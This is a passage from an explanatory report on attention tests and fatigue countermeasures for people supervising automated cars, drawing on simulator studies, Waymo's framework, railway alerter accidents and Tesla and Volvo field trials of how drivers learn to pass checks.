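The experiment also shows why an acknowledgement should not change how the car drives, and in particular should never cancel its braking. Kuribayashi and colleagues asked people only to dismiss unnecessary caution, because people are bad at noticing what an automated system has missed. If the driver does nothing, the car slows down, which is safe. A careless response is dangerous because it makes the car keep going towards someone who is about to cross. If drivers had to acknowledge every pedestrian by touch to prove that they were awake, many of their responses would become careless.

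### How much of the driver's time it takes

Suppose each acknowledgement takes 1.5 seconds. On a busy street with 200 pedestrians an hour, the driver would spend 300 seconds acknowledging them, or 8% of the time. A filter that kept only the 20 most relevant pedestrians would reduce this to under 1%, but a lapse would be much less likely to include a test. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to a lapse of 26.5 seconds, assuming the pedestrians appear at random.

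| Acknowledgements per hour | Share of the driver's time | Chance that at least one falls within the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Pedestrians also come in groups. At 1.5 seconds each, acknowledging ten people near a bus stop could take up 15 of the 20 seconds before the car reaches them, when the driver most needs to watch what they do. Letting the driver acknowledge a group with a single response would help. A driver can say "pedestrian left" while watching the road, whereas touching a screen means looking away, and at 30 mph the car travels 20 metres in 1.5 seconds.

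Simple prompts can take just as much time. If Uber's 30-second challenges followed one another without a break, a driver would respond at least 120 times an hour, and up to 360 times if each response came ten seconds into the challenge. At 1.5 seconds each, the responses would take 5% to 15% of the driver's time.

The bottom row of the table describes an empty motorway, where there are no pedestrians to acknowledge. Monotony is worst there, so a test based on pedestrians checks drivers most often when they already have plenty to watch, and not at all when they are most likely to drift off. To test drivers there, the car would need to use other objects, such as road signs, overpasses or merging lorries, or fall back on lights and buttons. Donnelly and colleagues want shorter intervals between prompts on empty highways for this reason. Cohen also suggests more frequent prompts at high speed,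 or when the car is having trouble keeping to its lane.

### Pedestrians the car has missed

The car can prompt drivers only about pedestrians it has detected, and those are the ones it is least likely to hit. A supervising driver matters most when the car has missed someone, but then it can't prompt the driver or score the response, so a driver could acknowledge every pedestrian the car detects and still not see the one it misses.

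The car detects some people but misjudges them. In Tempe, the software did not place the woman in the car's path until the last second and a half before impact, so a filter based on predicted paths would have excluded her until it was too late. Cohen's idea of requesting labels for objects that the software recognises with low confidence would cover some of these cases, but not those where the software is confident and wrong.

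Testing drivers only on pedestrians the car detects could still show whether they are paying attention. A driver who is looking at a phone will miss both detected and undetected pedestrians, so one who reliably notices the detected ones is probably watching the road and has a good chance of noticing the others. Airport screening provides some support for this, since screeners who caught more fictional weapons also caught more real ones.

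But the pedestrians a car misses are more likely than the ones it detects to be in the dark, partly hidden or somewhere unexpected, which makes them harder for people to see as well. And if the car always points out the pedestrians who matter, drivers may start watching for its prompts instead of for pedestrians.

A company with a fleet of test vehicles could check this by having its safety drivers report pedestrians unprompted. Reviewers, or better software with more time, would then search the recordings for pedestrians the car had missed. If the reply is right, drivers who report more of the pedestrians the car detected should also report more of the ones it missed, when the lighting and distance are similar.

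This would take a lot of driving. Suppose that the better-scoring half of the drivers report 90% of the pedestrians the car misses and the other half report 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 200 missed pedestrians for each half, or 400 in all. If drivers meet 20 relevant pedestrians an hour and the car misses one in 1,000, that would take 20,000 hours, or 20 days for a hundred cars driving ten hours a day. These numbers are invented, but a large company could probably answer the question with recordings from its ordinary operations.

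### Prompts based on the map

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a "monitoring request" that the car gives before every zebra crossing, where pedestrians are likely, whether or not anyone is there. A real car could locate crossings using satellite positioning and a detailed map, so it would still give the request when its cameras had missed someone.

A simulator study recruited 41 people and analysed the results of 38. The participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself through towns and countryside. They didn't have to supervise it continuously, so the system was closer to Level 3 than Level 2. Each of the two main drives had five zebra crossings, and pedestrians stepped out at two of them. Five seconds before a collision, the car told the driver to take over. In one of the drives, it also said "please monitor" seven seconds before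 that.

| | With monitoring request | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes already on the road when the take-over request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| Average time to start braking after the take-over request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Workload, as rated by participants (0 to 100) | 20.6 | 26.5 |

Lu and colleagues calculate that the gain of 0.44 seconds would take an extra 13 km/h (8 mph) off the car's speed in hard braking. Of the 38 participants, 31 preferred the system with monitoring requests, and only one driver braked at a crossing with no pedestrians.

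The monitoring request only reminded drivers to pay attention, since the car did not check whether they obeyed. Adding an eye tracker and a deadline would turn it into a test. The slowest participant took 3.84 seconds to look up, so everyone would have passed with a four-second limit. But they had just heard a spoken instruction, so looking up is weak evidence of what they were doing before it. Between crossings they watched the road only 18% of the time, about the same as in the drive without monitoring requests.

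Real crossings are empty most of the time, so drivers may stop responding to the prompts. Lu and colleagues cite work by Tijerina and colleagues that found this "cry wolf" effect with frequent warnings, and they acknowledge that the drives in their study were too short to rule it out. A prompt at every crossing also does not protect people who cross elsewhere.

In a final drive, the car gave the monitoring request but no take-over request when pedestrians stepped out, much as would happen if it had failed to detect them. Most participants braked in time, though they started about half a second later on average than at the second take-over request in the drive with monitoring requests. Three of the 38 hit the pedestrians, although all three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been relying on the take-over request. Before the experiment,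 the researchers had told all participants that this request would come only if the car detected the danger.

With so few crashes, the true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. The experiment also had no drive in which the car missed the pedestrians and gave no prompt, so it can't show whether the monitoring request made these crashes more or less likely. But the three drivers would have passed any test that only required them to look up and hold the wheel. Lu and colleagues suspect that the earlier drives had taught people to respond to the car's request instead of to the pedestrians. They propose varying how often a take-over request follows a monitoring request to see whether that changes how much drivers rely on it.

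## Attention tests and driver fatigue

Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, so an attention test might relieve it as well as detect it. A driver on an empty motorway may welcome a question every few minutes. On a crowded street, the same question adds work when the driver is already busy. Too many questions are likely to annoy drivers on any road.

### How much stimulation helps

Psychologists often describe this trade-off as an inverted U, meaning that people perform best with a moderate amount of stimulation and worse with much less or much more. Favaro and colleagues cite it to explain why Waymo's safety drivers should have small tasks to do while they supervise. The simplest curve of this shape is

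P = P₀ − k(a − a₀)²

Here a is the driver's current level of stimulation, a₀ is the ideal level, P₀ is performance at that level, and k sets how steeply performance falls on either side of it. A test that adds stimulation t helps a bored driver as long as t is less than 2(a₀ − a), which is twice the shortfall. If the driver is already at or above the ideal level, any test makes performance worse.

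The evidence for the curve is weaker than its popularity suggests. People usually trace it to a 1908 experiment in which Yerkes and Dodson trained mice with electric shocks. Medium shocks worked best on a hard task, but the strongest shocks worked best on an easy one. The curve is also hard to refute. If a task improves someone's driving, a researcher can say the driver had too little stimulation before, and if it worsens the driving, that the driver now has too much.

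An experiment by Oron-Gilad, Ronen and Shinar is more directly relevant. *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, by Atchley, Chan and Gregersen, cites it as evidence for such tasks. Twelve professional truck drivers drove a simulator while doing one of three tasks. A trivia game kept their driving from deteriorating and made them more alert. A test of working memory slowed their driving and left them feeling more tired. The least demanding task, which measured reaction times, made them feel sleepier.

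These results look like an inverted U, with one task too easy, one too hard and one about right, but the tasks also differed in how interesting they were, and most drivers preferred the trivia. The result for the reaction-time task suggests that the simplest attention tests may add to the monotony instead of relieving it, since pressing a button when a light comes on is much the same task.

### Waymo's cognitive tasks

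Waymo's safety drivers already have some things to do besides watching, such as commenting on how the car drives and labelling what they see. The company's fatigue framework adds "interactive cognitive tasks" for times when this activity dries up. Favaro and colleagues describe them roughly as follows:

1. The car measures the time or distance since the driver last did something it can record.
2. When the gap is long enough, the car gives an audible prompt. Engineers can vary the length of the gap so that experienced drivers can't predict the prompt.
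3. The driver responds, for instance by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel to answer a question about the driving conditions.
4. If the driver answers wrongly or takes too long, the car sets another task.
5. A second miss leads to an intervention. The car may sound an alert, or support staff may call the driver or start watching live video. They can suggest a break, and if the driver seems very tired, the car may have to pull over.

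The tasks come more often when the drive is monotonous, because their benefit is short-lived and a busy driver doesn't need them. Drivers who have recently missed tasks or responded slowly may also get more of them. This is sensible if drowsiness was the cause, but extra tasks would make things worse if the drivers were busy with traffic.

Drivers may ignore any task at any time. This rule is necessary because hunting for the right button while a cyclist swerves in front of the car is more dangerous than failing the test. But it makes a missed task harder to interpret, since the record is the same whether the driver ignored the task or slept through it. Setting tasks only after a quiet spell reduces this problem, as does repeating the task before anyone intervenes. The car could also disregard a miss if the driver braked or steered just after the prompt.

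Waymo's framework includes another test for drivers who switch off the automation by accident, for example by knocking the accelerator when the car hits a pothole. The car sounds an alert when control changes hands. If the driver's behaviour suggests that they haven't noticed, the car sounds a second alert that they must answer, and it can notify support staff if they don't. In an emergency the car can skip the second alert, because it might distract a driver who took over on purpose.

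Favaro and colleagues say Waymo concluded from more than ten years of road-testing data that prevention and monitoring were not enough without tasks of this kind. They do not report a controlled trial comparing drivers with and without the tasks, and they acknowledge that most research on such countermeasures is about other kinds of work.

### Effects on sleepiness

Favaro and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Gershon and colleagues to support the claim that the benefits are short-lived. Ten people each completed two 140-minute drives in a simulator, one of which included a spoken trivia game that began after an hour. The game raised physiological signs of arousal, made the drivers feel more alert and improved their driving. The effect on arousal was immediate but lasted only about as long as the game.

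Atchley and colleagues found a similar benefit late in a 90-minute simulated drive. They analysed data from 40 students, ten in each of four groups, who all steered the car themselves. A recorded voice said a word every four seconds, and the driver replied with the first word that came to mind. One group did this only in about the last ten minutes. Their lane position became steadier, with its standard deviation falling from 0.51 to 0.38 metres, and recordings of their brain activity also suggested greater alertness. Over the same period, the standard deviation was 0.55 metres for drivers with no task and 0.46 metres for those listening to a radio show.

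Another group did the word task for the first ten minutes, then for two minutes of every ten after that. By the end their figure was 0.49 metres, not significantly better than with no task. Atchley and colleagues conclude that a task should come when the driver is most tired. That may be right, but the late group probably also spent more of the final stretch talking, so the amount of stimulation, as well as its timing, could explain the difference.

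In either case, drivers had far more to do than they would in an attention test. Ten minutes of the word task contain up to 150 words, while an attention test with one question every two minutes would contain five questions in that time.

In a more recent experiment, *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 40 people in a real automated car, a Level 3 prototype that drove repetitive laps of a closed track. On the second-to-last lap, a voice assistant talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation. Everyone rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before and after that lap.

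The people who had talked to the assistant became less sleepy and were significantly more alert than the others afterward. But they gave their second rating only about a minute after the conversation ended, and Cockram and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts. The participants also knew whether they had had a conversation, which may have influenced their ratings.

Nearly all the participants thought the assistant helped wake them up, though one called it "alerting, but, yeah, really boring". Drivers who hadn't become sleepy were more likely to find it distracting. One participant suggested a check every ten minutes and another suggested a short conversation every twenty, so drivers might not put up with a check every two minutes.

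The closest match to a schedule of short tests is a simulator experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, summarised by Cockram and colleagues. During a 30-minute Level 3 drive, a voice gave hazard alerts or reminders, or made small talk, every three minutes. Drivers who heard the voice were less sleepy than those who didn't, and had no microsleeps. Huang and colleagues found that both frequent and infrequent conversations raised arousal compared with none, so frequency may matter less than expected.

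If each test rouses a sleep-deprived driver for a minute or two, the driver could pass one test after another and keep driving when they ought to stop. A car that uses tests to relieve boredom therefore needs another way to detect sleepiness, such as a camera that measures how long the driver's eyes stay closed.

### Effects on noticing hazards and taking over

Being awake doesn't guarantee that a driver notices more of the road. Atchley and colleagues put billboards along the route and later asked the drivers to recall them. Drivers who did the word task on and off throughout the drive remembered 34%, compared with 64% for those with no task. Drivers who started the task late in the drive also remembered 64%, but they had already passed most of the billboards by then, so this doesn't show that a late task is harmless. Billboard recall also may not show how well drivers notice hazards, because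 they can safely ignore a fast-food advertisement but not a pedestrian.

A prompt about the road may keep drivers more alert than an unrelated task. In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) studied 39 people on a monotonous simulated motorway. The car controlled its speed while they steered. They had to take back full control if an electronic road sign showed a particular warning about roadworks, and to respond when the car in front braked. When the car read the signs aloud, drivers processed the messages better and stayed more vigilant over the whole drive. Because they were steering, these drivers had more to do than someone who only supervises.

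Prompts can also distract drivers. One person who tried Cockram's assistant worried that asking drivers what was around the car would make some of them look away from the road. Even a task that leaves the eyes free can slow a driver's response to a silent failure, as the listening task did in the experiment by Mole and colleagues.

Evidence on takeovers is more limited. Cockram and colleagues report that in a follow-up to Mahajan's experiment, drivers with the voice assistant were 39% more likely to take over successfully. Their own track study included a takeover, but they didn't analyse it.

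Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had 38 people take over a simulated car after a spoken request, because either a pedestrian had entered the road or a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Beforehand, the drivers had a conversation, did a memory task or did nothing extra. Neither activity significantly changed how long the takeover lasted. The drivers also rated the memory-task trials as less mentally demanding than those with no task, which is surprising if the task was supposed to burden them.

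Azimi and colleagues timed each takeover from the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals until the car was clear of the hazard. A driver who took two seconds longer to react could therefore get the same result, so their findings can't rule out that tasks slow drivers down. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) also points out that a driver can respond quickly and still handle the car badly.

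None of these experiments tested whether brief tests over several hours make people better at catching silent failures, which is what matters most for a supervising driver. The evidence for using tests against passive fatigue comes mainly from longer, more engaging tasks, and from people who were steering or waiting for a takeover request.

### Working out a schedule

Suppose a safety driver on a four-hour shift gets a three-second task every two minutes. The 120 tasks take six minutes in total, or 2.5% of the shift. If the car makes an error at a random moment, there is a 2.5% chance that the driver is busy with a task.

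The load at the worst times can be much heavier than the average. Suppose things the car detects on the road trigger the tasks, and half of the tasks fall in the busiest 20 minutes. The driver then gets a task every 20 seconds during that period, and the tasks take up 15% of it. If half of the car's errors also happen in those 20 minutes, the chance that an error coincides with a task rises to about 8%, even though the total number of tasks hasn't changed. For the rest of the shift, when boredom is more likely, the tasks come nearly four minutes apart.

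Waymo's method does the opposite, because a driver who is busy commenting or labelling keeps resetting the timer. If the driver does something the car can record at random moments, at an average rate of λ times a minute, and the car sets a task after T minutes of inactivity, the expected number of tasks per minute is

λ / (exp(λT) − 1)

The formula divides the chance that a gap lasts longer than T, which is exp(−λT), by the average time between resets, which is (1 − exp(−λT))/λ. With T set at two minutes, it gives these figures for a four-hour shift.

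| Driver's own activity | Tasks in four hours | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 2.5% |
| Once every two minutes on average | 70 | 1.5% |
| Once every 30 seconds on average | 9 | 0.2% |

A driver who has gone quiet gets all the tasks, but most are skipped for an active driver. The weakness is that a driver can be active without paying attention. Someone who talks about the car's driving every 30 seconds will get hardly any tasks, whether or not they are watching the road.

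Timing also affects how soon a test reaches a driver who has fallen asleep.

| When the car sets a task | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every two minutes exactly | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| At random, every two minutes on average | 2 minutes | No limit |
| After two minutes of inactivity | 1 to 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

Tests at fixed intervals reach a sleeping driver soonest on average, but drivers can predict them. Completely random timing prevents this but leaves occasional long gaps, with an 8% chance that a sleeping driver will wait more than five minutes for a test. Picking each interval at random between one and three minutes is a compromise. A sleeping driver then waits 65 seconds on average and three minutes at most, although drivers may learn that they can relax for the first minute after each test.

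Even a one-minute wait is long on a motorway, where a car doing 65 mph covers more than a mile in that time. Giving the driver a second chance after the first missed test adds to the delay. Tests at this rate could help manage fatigue over a shift, but they can't replace a camera that sounds an alarm when the driver's eyes close.

Predictable timing seems to help drivers who are about to take the wheel, because they can prepare. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues in which the car handed control back either at fixed intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. People drove better after the fixed handovers. This does not mean that attention tests should be predictable too, because they are meant to measure whether the driver was attentive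 without any preparation.

### Breaks, shifts and a second person

Driving for a few minutes changes the driver's activity more than answering a question does, and it keeps up the driver's skills. But switching control too often can be tiring. Cabrall and colleagues cite an experiment by Scallen and colleagues in which people switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. Handing control to a bored driver every 20 minutes might be reasonable, but it would be dangerous if the driver were falling asleep.

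Atchley and colleagues say that stopping for a break or a nap is the best remedy for fatigue, and that music and open windows help only briefly. Favaro and colleagues recommend letting safety drivers take a break whenever they want one, and inviting them to take one if a camera, a human observer or a run of missed tasks suggests that they are tired. Drivers also regularly rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9, and a rating of 6 or more is a sign that they should consider a break.

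The employer isn't supposed to use drivers' ratings of their own fatigue to judge performance, because drivers would then have a reason to claim they were alert. Tired drivers can also do other work away from the road, so they don't lose the shift by admitting fatigue. When start times have to change, Favaro and colleagues recommend moving them later rather than earlier, because this disrupts sleep less.

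Three ten-minute breaks in a four-hour shift take the car off the road for half an hour, while 120 short test tasks take six minutes of the driver's time. Breaks may also come too late. In Google's early trial, incautious behaviour was already common in sessions of more than half an hour, so a driver's attention could lapse well before an hourly break. Shorter shifts have the same limitation, although they reduce the fatigue that builds up over the day. Tests could check attention between breaks, and a driver who missed several in a row could take the next break early.

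A second person in the car might seem more reliable than either. Favaro and colleagues give four reasons not to depend on one:

- The second person sits beside the driver and faces forward, so they can't see the driver's face clearly. They may also have other work to do.
- Drivers take pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and are reluctant to report one they like. Some timed their breaks to suit the other person instead of themselves.
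- Each person may leave the problem to the other. Drivers tended to assume that they were fine until their colleague said otherwise.
- The second person has to stay alert too, which is hard if their only job is to watch the driver.

These reasons come from Waymo's own observations and discussions with its drivers, and Favaro and colleagues give no figures. Waymo also saves money by putting one person in a car instead of two. Still, the reasons are plausible, and Waymo's framework still recommends that new safety drivers start out with a second person. The objections also apply more to drowsiness than to distraction, because a colleague can usually see a driver's phone even when they can't see the driver's eyelids.

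Waymo instead sends video of the driver to trained observers elsewhere. When the camera system flags a driver as drowsy, several observers rate the video independently, without knowing whether it comes from an alarm or a routine check. They have a better view than someone in the passenger seat and less reason to protect the driver out of friendship. Watching video is also monotonous, so the observers may need attention tests too.

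Owners of consumer cars have no supervisor to send them on a break and usually no trained colleague beside them. Their cars could suggest a rest after a certain time, as many already do, or limit how long they will steer without a pause. Cabrall and colleagues think time limits are a practical place to start because they are simple. A time limit is the same for alert and drowsy drivers, but a car that also tested attention could shorten it for drivers who failed.

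### Testing among the other options

Cabrall and colleagues sorted ways of keeping supervisors engaged into six groups. Three raters then applied these groups to 34 publications on people supervising automated systems, mostly outside driving. The raters could choose more than one group for each publication.

| Approach | Example | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Don't sell partial automation | Under 5% |
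| Reduce the amount of supervising | Time limits, or alternating with manual driving | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Make the car seem less capable than it is | Under 20% |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | Points for good supervision | About 50% |
| Support the driver's understanding | Show clearly what the automation is doing | About 70% or more |
| Use information from the surroundings and the task | Relate the car's behaviour to nearby traffic | About 70% or more |

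The shares show what researchers recommend, not what works. They also depend on a loose classification, since all three raters agreed on the best group for only six of the 34 publications. The search was for ways of "keeping" attention in supervisory control, so it was bound to find few papers arguing that nobody should have to supervise. Banks and colleagues, whose work Cabrall and colleagues discuss separately, came close to that position. They filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot, saw signs of complacency, and concluded that a person should either drive or have no part in the driving.

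Attention tests fall into more than one group. Templeton's threat to disable the feature for inattentive drivers is a form of training by punishment. A prompt about a pedestrian uses information from the surroundings. Deliberate errors fit best with changing how the driver's role feels. Cabrall and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the designer Donald Norman, who suggested that a car could keep precise control while giving its driver "the perception of loose, wobbly controllability", so that the driver would take more care.

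Price and colleagues tried something similar in a simulator, by having the automation hold the middle of the lane more tightly or more loosely to indicate how capable it was. The drivers' trust changed with how tightly the car held the lane. A car that drove a little loosely whenever its sensors were working poorly would give drivers accurate information without requiring a response. Driving loosely all the time to keep people alert would mislead them about the car's ability, and Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that some people may consider this unethical.

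## How drivers learn to pass without paying attention

A driver who takes the same attention test hundreds of times gets better at passing it, but may not get better at watching the road. Railways have dealt with this problem for decades. Many trains have a vigilance device, or "alerter", which stops the train unless the driver regularly does something that suggests they are awake.

### Train drivers who responded while half asleep

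Aboukhalil (2006), in *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, traces the development of devices that monitor train drivers. The dead man's pedal stops the train if the driver's foot comes off it, but holding it down for a whole shift is tiring. Other designs used a timer that the driver had to keep resetting with a button. Drivers found this a nuisance, so manufacturers built activity monitors, which also reset the timer whenever the driver uses the throttle, brakes, horn or another control.

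In one model, a driver going faster than 30 mph who touches nothing else has to reset the system once per mile, or every 3,600/v seconds, where v is the speed in mph. At 60 mph, that is 60 resets an hour. The signal and the response are always the same, so the response soon takes no thought. Aboukhalil says drivers still press the button when drowsy or lightly asleep, and cites anecdotes about drivers making the same movement at home in bed.

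The NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) describes a train driver who may have reset his alerter, a device that checks whether the driver is alert, while partly asleep. At about 3 a.m., his freight train passed a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another train, killing three people. He had been awake for more than 17 hours, and he remembered calling out the stop signal and then nothing until he saw the other train's headlight. The alerter was working. A sleep researcher had told the NTSB that a sleeping person can perceive a familiar signal and respond by reflex, so the NTSB concluded that the driver could have reset the alerter without fully waking.

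The alerter's light may not have come on at all, since it was set to come on after 60 seconds without a reset. The driver last moved the throttle about 2,500 feet before the collision, at roughly 26 mph, and hit the emergency brake ten seconds before impact. Only about 56 seconds passed between the two actions.

A 2004 train collision at Macdona, Texas, provides stronger evidence. In the previous 31 hours, the driver had spent about an hour and a half in bed and napped on a sofa. He passed a warning signal at 46 mph, sounded the horn and eased the throttle by one notch, which kept the alerter from sounding. But he didn't dim his headlight for the train beside him, and he did nothing when the stop signal came into view. The NTSB called such control movements "highly practiced, nearly reflexive, motor responses", which a driver can make while too sleepy to interpret a signal.

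Activity monitors may also register activity that doesn't come from the driver. In another collision, the NTSB found that an automatic horn sequencer had stopped the alerter from working while the crew slept. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015) reports that the agency issued urgent recommendations to ensure that alerters work as intended. The timers that Waymo and Cohen describe for safety drivers also count routine activity as a sign of alertness, so they could have similar problems.

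### The search for a better alerter

After Sugar Valley, the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, to work out the best design for an alerter. The FRA paid for proposals to stop drivers resetting alerters by reflex, but the contractor withdrew. It saw no market for the device because railways were expected to adopt systems that automatically stop a train before it hits another. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) then called for a "cognitive alerter" that drivers could not reset by reflex. The agency dropped the idea in 2002 after concluding that no such device existed.

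*Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared an ordinary alerter with a simple mental task during sessions of four or eight hours, by day and by night. The four participants in this first phase, all students, were too few to establish which worked better.

In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB was more optimistic about ordinary alerters. The recommendation followed a collision at Anding, Mississippi, that killed all four crew members after a train without an alerter ran a stop signal. The NTSB calculated that an alerter would have activated four or five times in the last four minutes, and thought the driver was unlikely to have been able to reset it every time by reflex without becoming more aware. That may be true of a driver who is only dozing, but nobody tested it, and the Macdona driver kept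 using his controls as he fell asleep.

A device that detects sleep also misses most lapses of attention. Niki Mok, writing for Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that problems with alertness and attention caused 49% of incidents in which British trains passed a stop signal. Drivers who were asleep or incapacitated accounted for another 4%. British railways have since turned to cameras. *Exploring the effectiveness of driver attention and alertness monitoring devices* (Leach, 2025) describes a 12-month trial at three train companies of a camera that sounds an alarm when the driver has a microsleep or looks away. In the United States, the FRA (2026) has been studying whether cameras like those in Ford's and GM's cars would suit locomotives.

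Ships have a similar device, the bridge navigational watch alarm. The officer on watch must respond every 3 to 12 minutes, and if they ignore a light and then a buzzer, it alerts another officer elsewhere on the ship. The long interval gives officers less practice at responding automatically, but an officer could be asleep for up to 12 minutes before the alarm starts. A car can't safely go unsupervised for that long, though a ship in open water may be able to.

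### A month with Tesla's reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation while they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers came from IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the time, Autopilot judged attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected too little, the car usually did the following:

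1. It showed an icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen, asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly.
2. After up to 15 seconds, it sounded a tone, and then a double tone.
3. It sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Only 72 of these went beyond the first stage, and 16 ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

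| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.1 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned to respond faster, and first-stage alerts became nearly half a second shorter after the first week. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on it in both the first week and the last. The larger change came after the alert ended, when drivers who let go of the wheel again were doing so about a second sooner by week four.

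In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough. These were false fails if the test was meant to check for hands on the wheel. The share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in week one to 43% in week four. Applying those shares to the first-stage rates in the table, alerts with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while alerts with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. So drivers seem to have learned to turn the wheel hard enough to avoid an alert, but also to have let go of it far more often.

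In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that drivers who learn that nudging the wheel counts as paying attention will nudge the wheel. The share of time drivers spent on other activities around first-stage alerts rose by nine percentage points between the first and last weeks, and so did the share they spent looking away from the road.

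Mueller is more hopeful. Long lapses became rarer, which shows that reminders can change behaviour, and reminders that come sooner and escalate faster might teach better habits. Both readings fit the data, but Harkey's describes what these drivers did, and the study didn't test the kind of reminders Mueller's depends on. The effect on safety is also unclear. Several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one, but the researchers examined only the time around alerts, so they can't say whether drivers were inattentive for more of the trip.

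The reminders also distracted drivers, who looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert but 56% of the time during it, mostly because they looked at the screen where the alert appeared.

### Hands on the wheel, attention elsewhere

Volvo's Pilot Assist also checked for hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Software updates during the study split them into three groups. The table gives the share of highway driving time they spent on distracting activities that needed their hands, such as eating, grooming, or using a phone or the car's controls.

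| | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Group B | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| Group C | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half of the month they were more distracted with it. Drivers in Group B kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time, so they met the system's requirement while spending a quarter of their time on something else. But the group used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in those last two weeks, so a few long meals could account for much of the increase in distraction.

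The figures for group C are more reliable because they cover 26 hours with Pilot Assist. These drivers had the newest warnings, which escalated in colour and sound, yet they were the most distracted from the start. This doesn't prove that the warnings failed, because group C also did more highway driving and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits.

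### Habit, timing and deception

Drivers can falsely pass an attention test by responding out of habit, by paying attention only when tested, or by deliberately deceiving the car. These problems need different remedies.

A driver can respond by habit without taking in the road. One remedy is to ask questions whose answers depend on the scene, so that no single movement is always right. If a question has four equally likely answers, a driver who always presses the same button passes 25% of the time. But attentive drivers make mistakes too. If they answer correctly 90% of the time, they wrongly fail one test in ten. Acting only after two wrong answers in a row cuts that to 1%, but the driver who always presses the same button then passes 44% of the time. Uber's rule against early responses would also block a reflexive press, but it fails attentive drivers who answer promptly.

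Other drivers pay attention only when they expect a test. Random timing stops them from predicting the test, but this achieves little if the deadline for responding is long. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for eight seconds and then at the road for two. The driver would see every visual prompt in time with a 15-second deadline, but only about half of them with a three-second deadline.

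A short deadline makes more drivers fail even though they are paying attention. The Autopilot drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back, and their times varied widely. If the times followed the kind of skewed distribution that Mueller and colleagues assumed in their analysis, a three-second limit would have failed about a third of these drivers, probably including some who were watching the road. Random timing also helps little if the prompt is a sound, because the driver can wait to hear it.

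A driver deliberately deceives the car by making it register a response or a sign of attention that the driver isn't giving. Adding a camera makes this harder, because the driver has to fool two systems that measure different things. How many attentive drivers fail the test depends on how the car combines the two systems' results.

This example uses the same failure rates as the earlier one, 5% for attentive drivers and 70% for inattentive ones, falling to 10% once the inattentive drivers have learned to pass. It also assumes that a camera wrongly flags attentive drivers 10% of the time and flags inattentive ones 80% of the time. If the camera's errors are independent of the test's, these invented figures give the following results.

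| The car acts when | Attentive drivers it wrongly fails | Inattentive drivers it catches | Inattentive drivers it catches after they learn to pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver fails the test | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| The camera flags the driver | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Both happen | 0.5% | 56% | 8% |
| Either happens | 14.5% | 94% | 82% |

Failing a driver only when both checks detect inattention nearly eliminates false fails. In a computer simulation of train drivers, Aboukhalil combined an activity monitor with a camera that watched the driver's eyelids. Requiring both to detect drowsiness cut false alarms to about a tenth and missed only a few per cent more drowsy drivers. But in the table, that rule is almost useless against someone who has learned to pass the test. Failing a driver when either check detects inattention works much better, but it would also fail about one attentive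 driver in seven.

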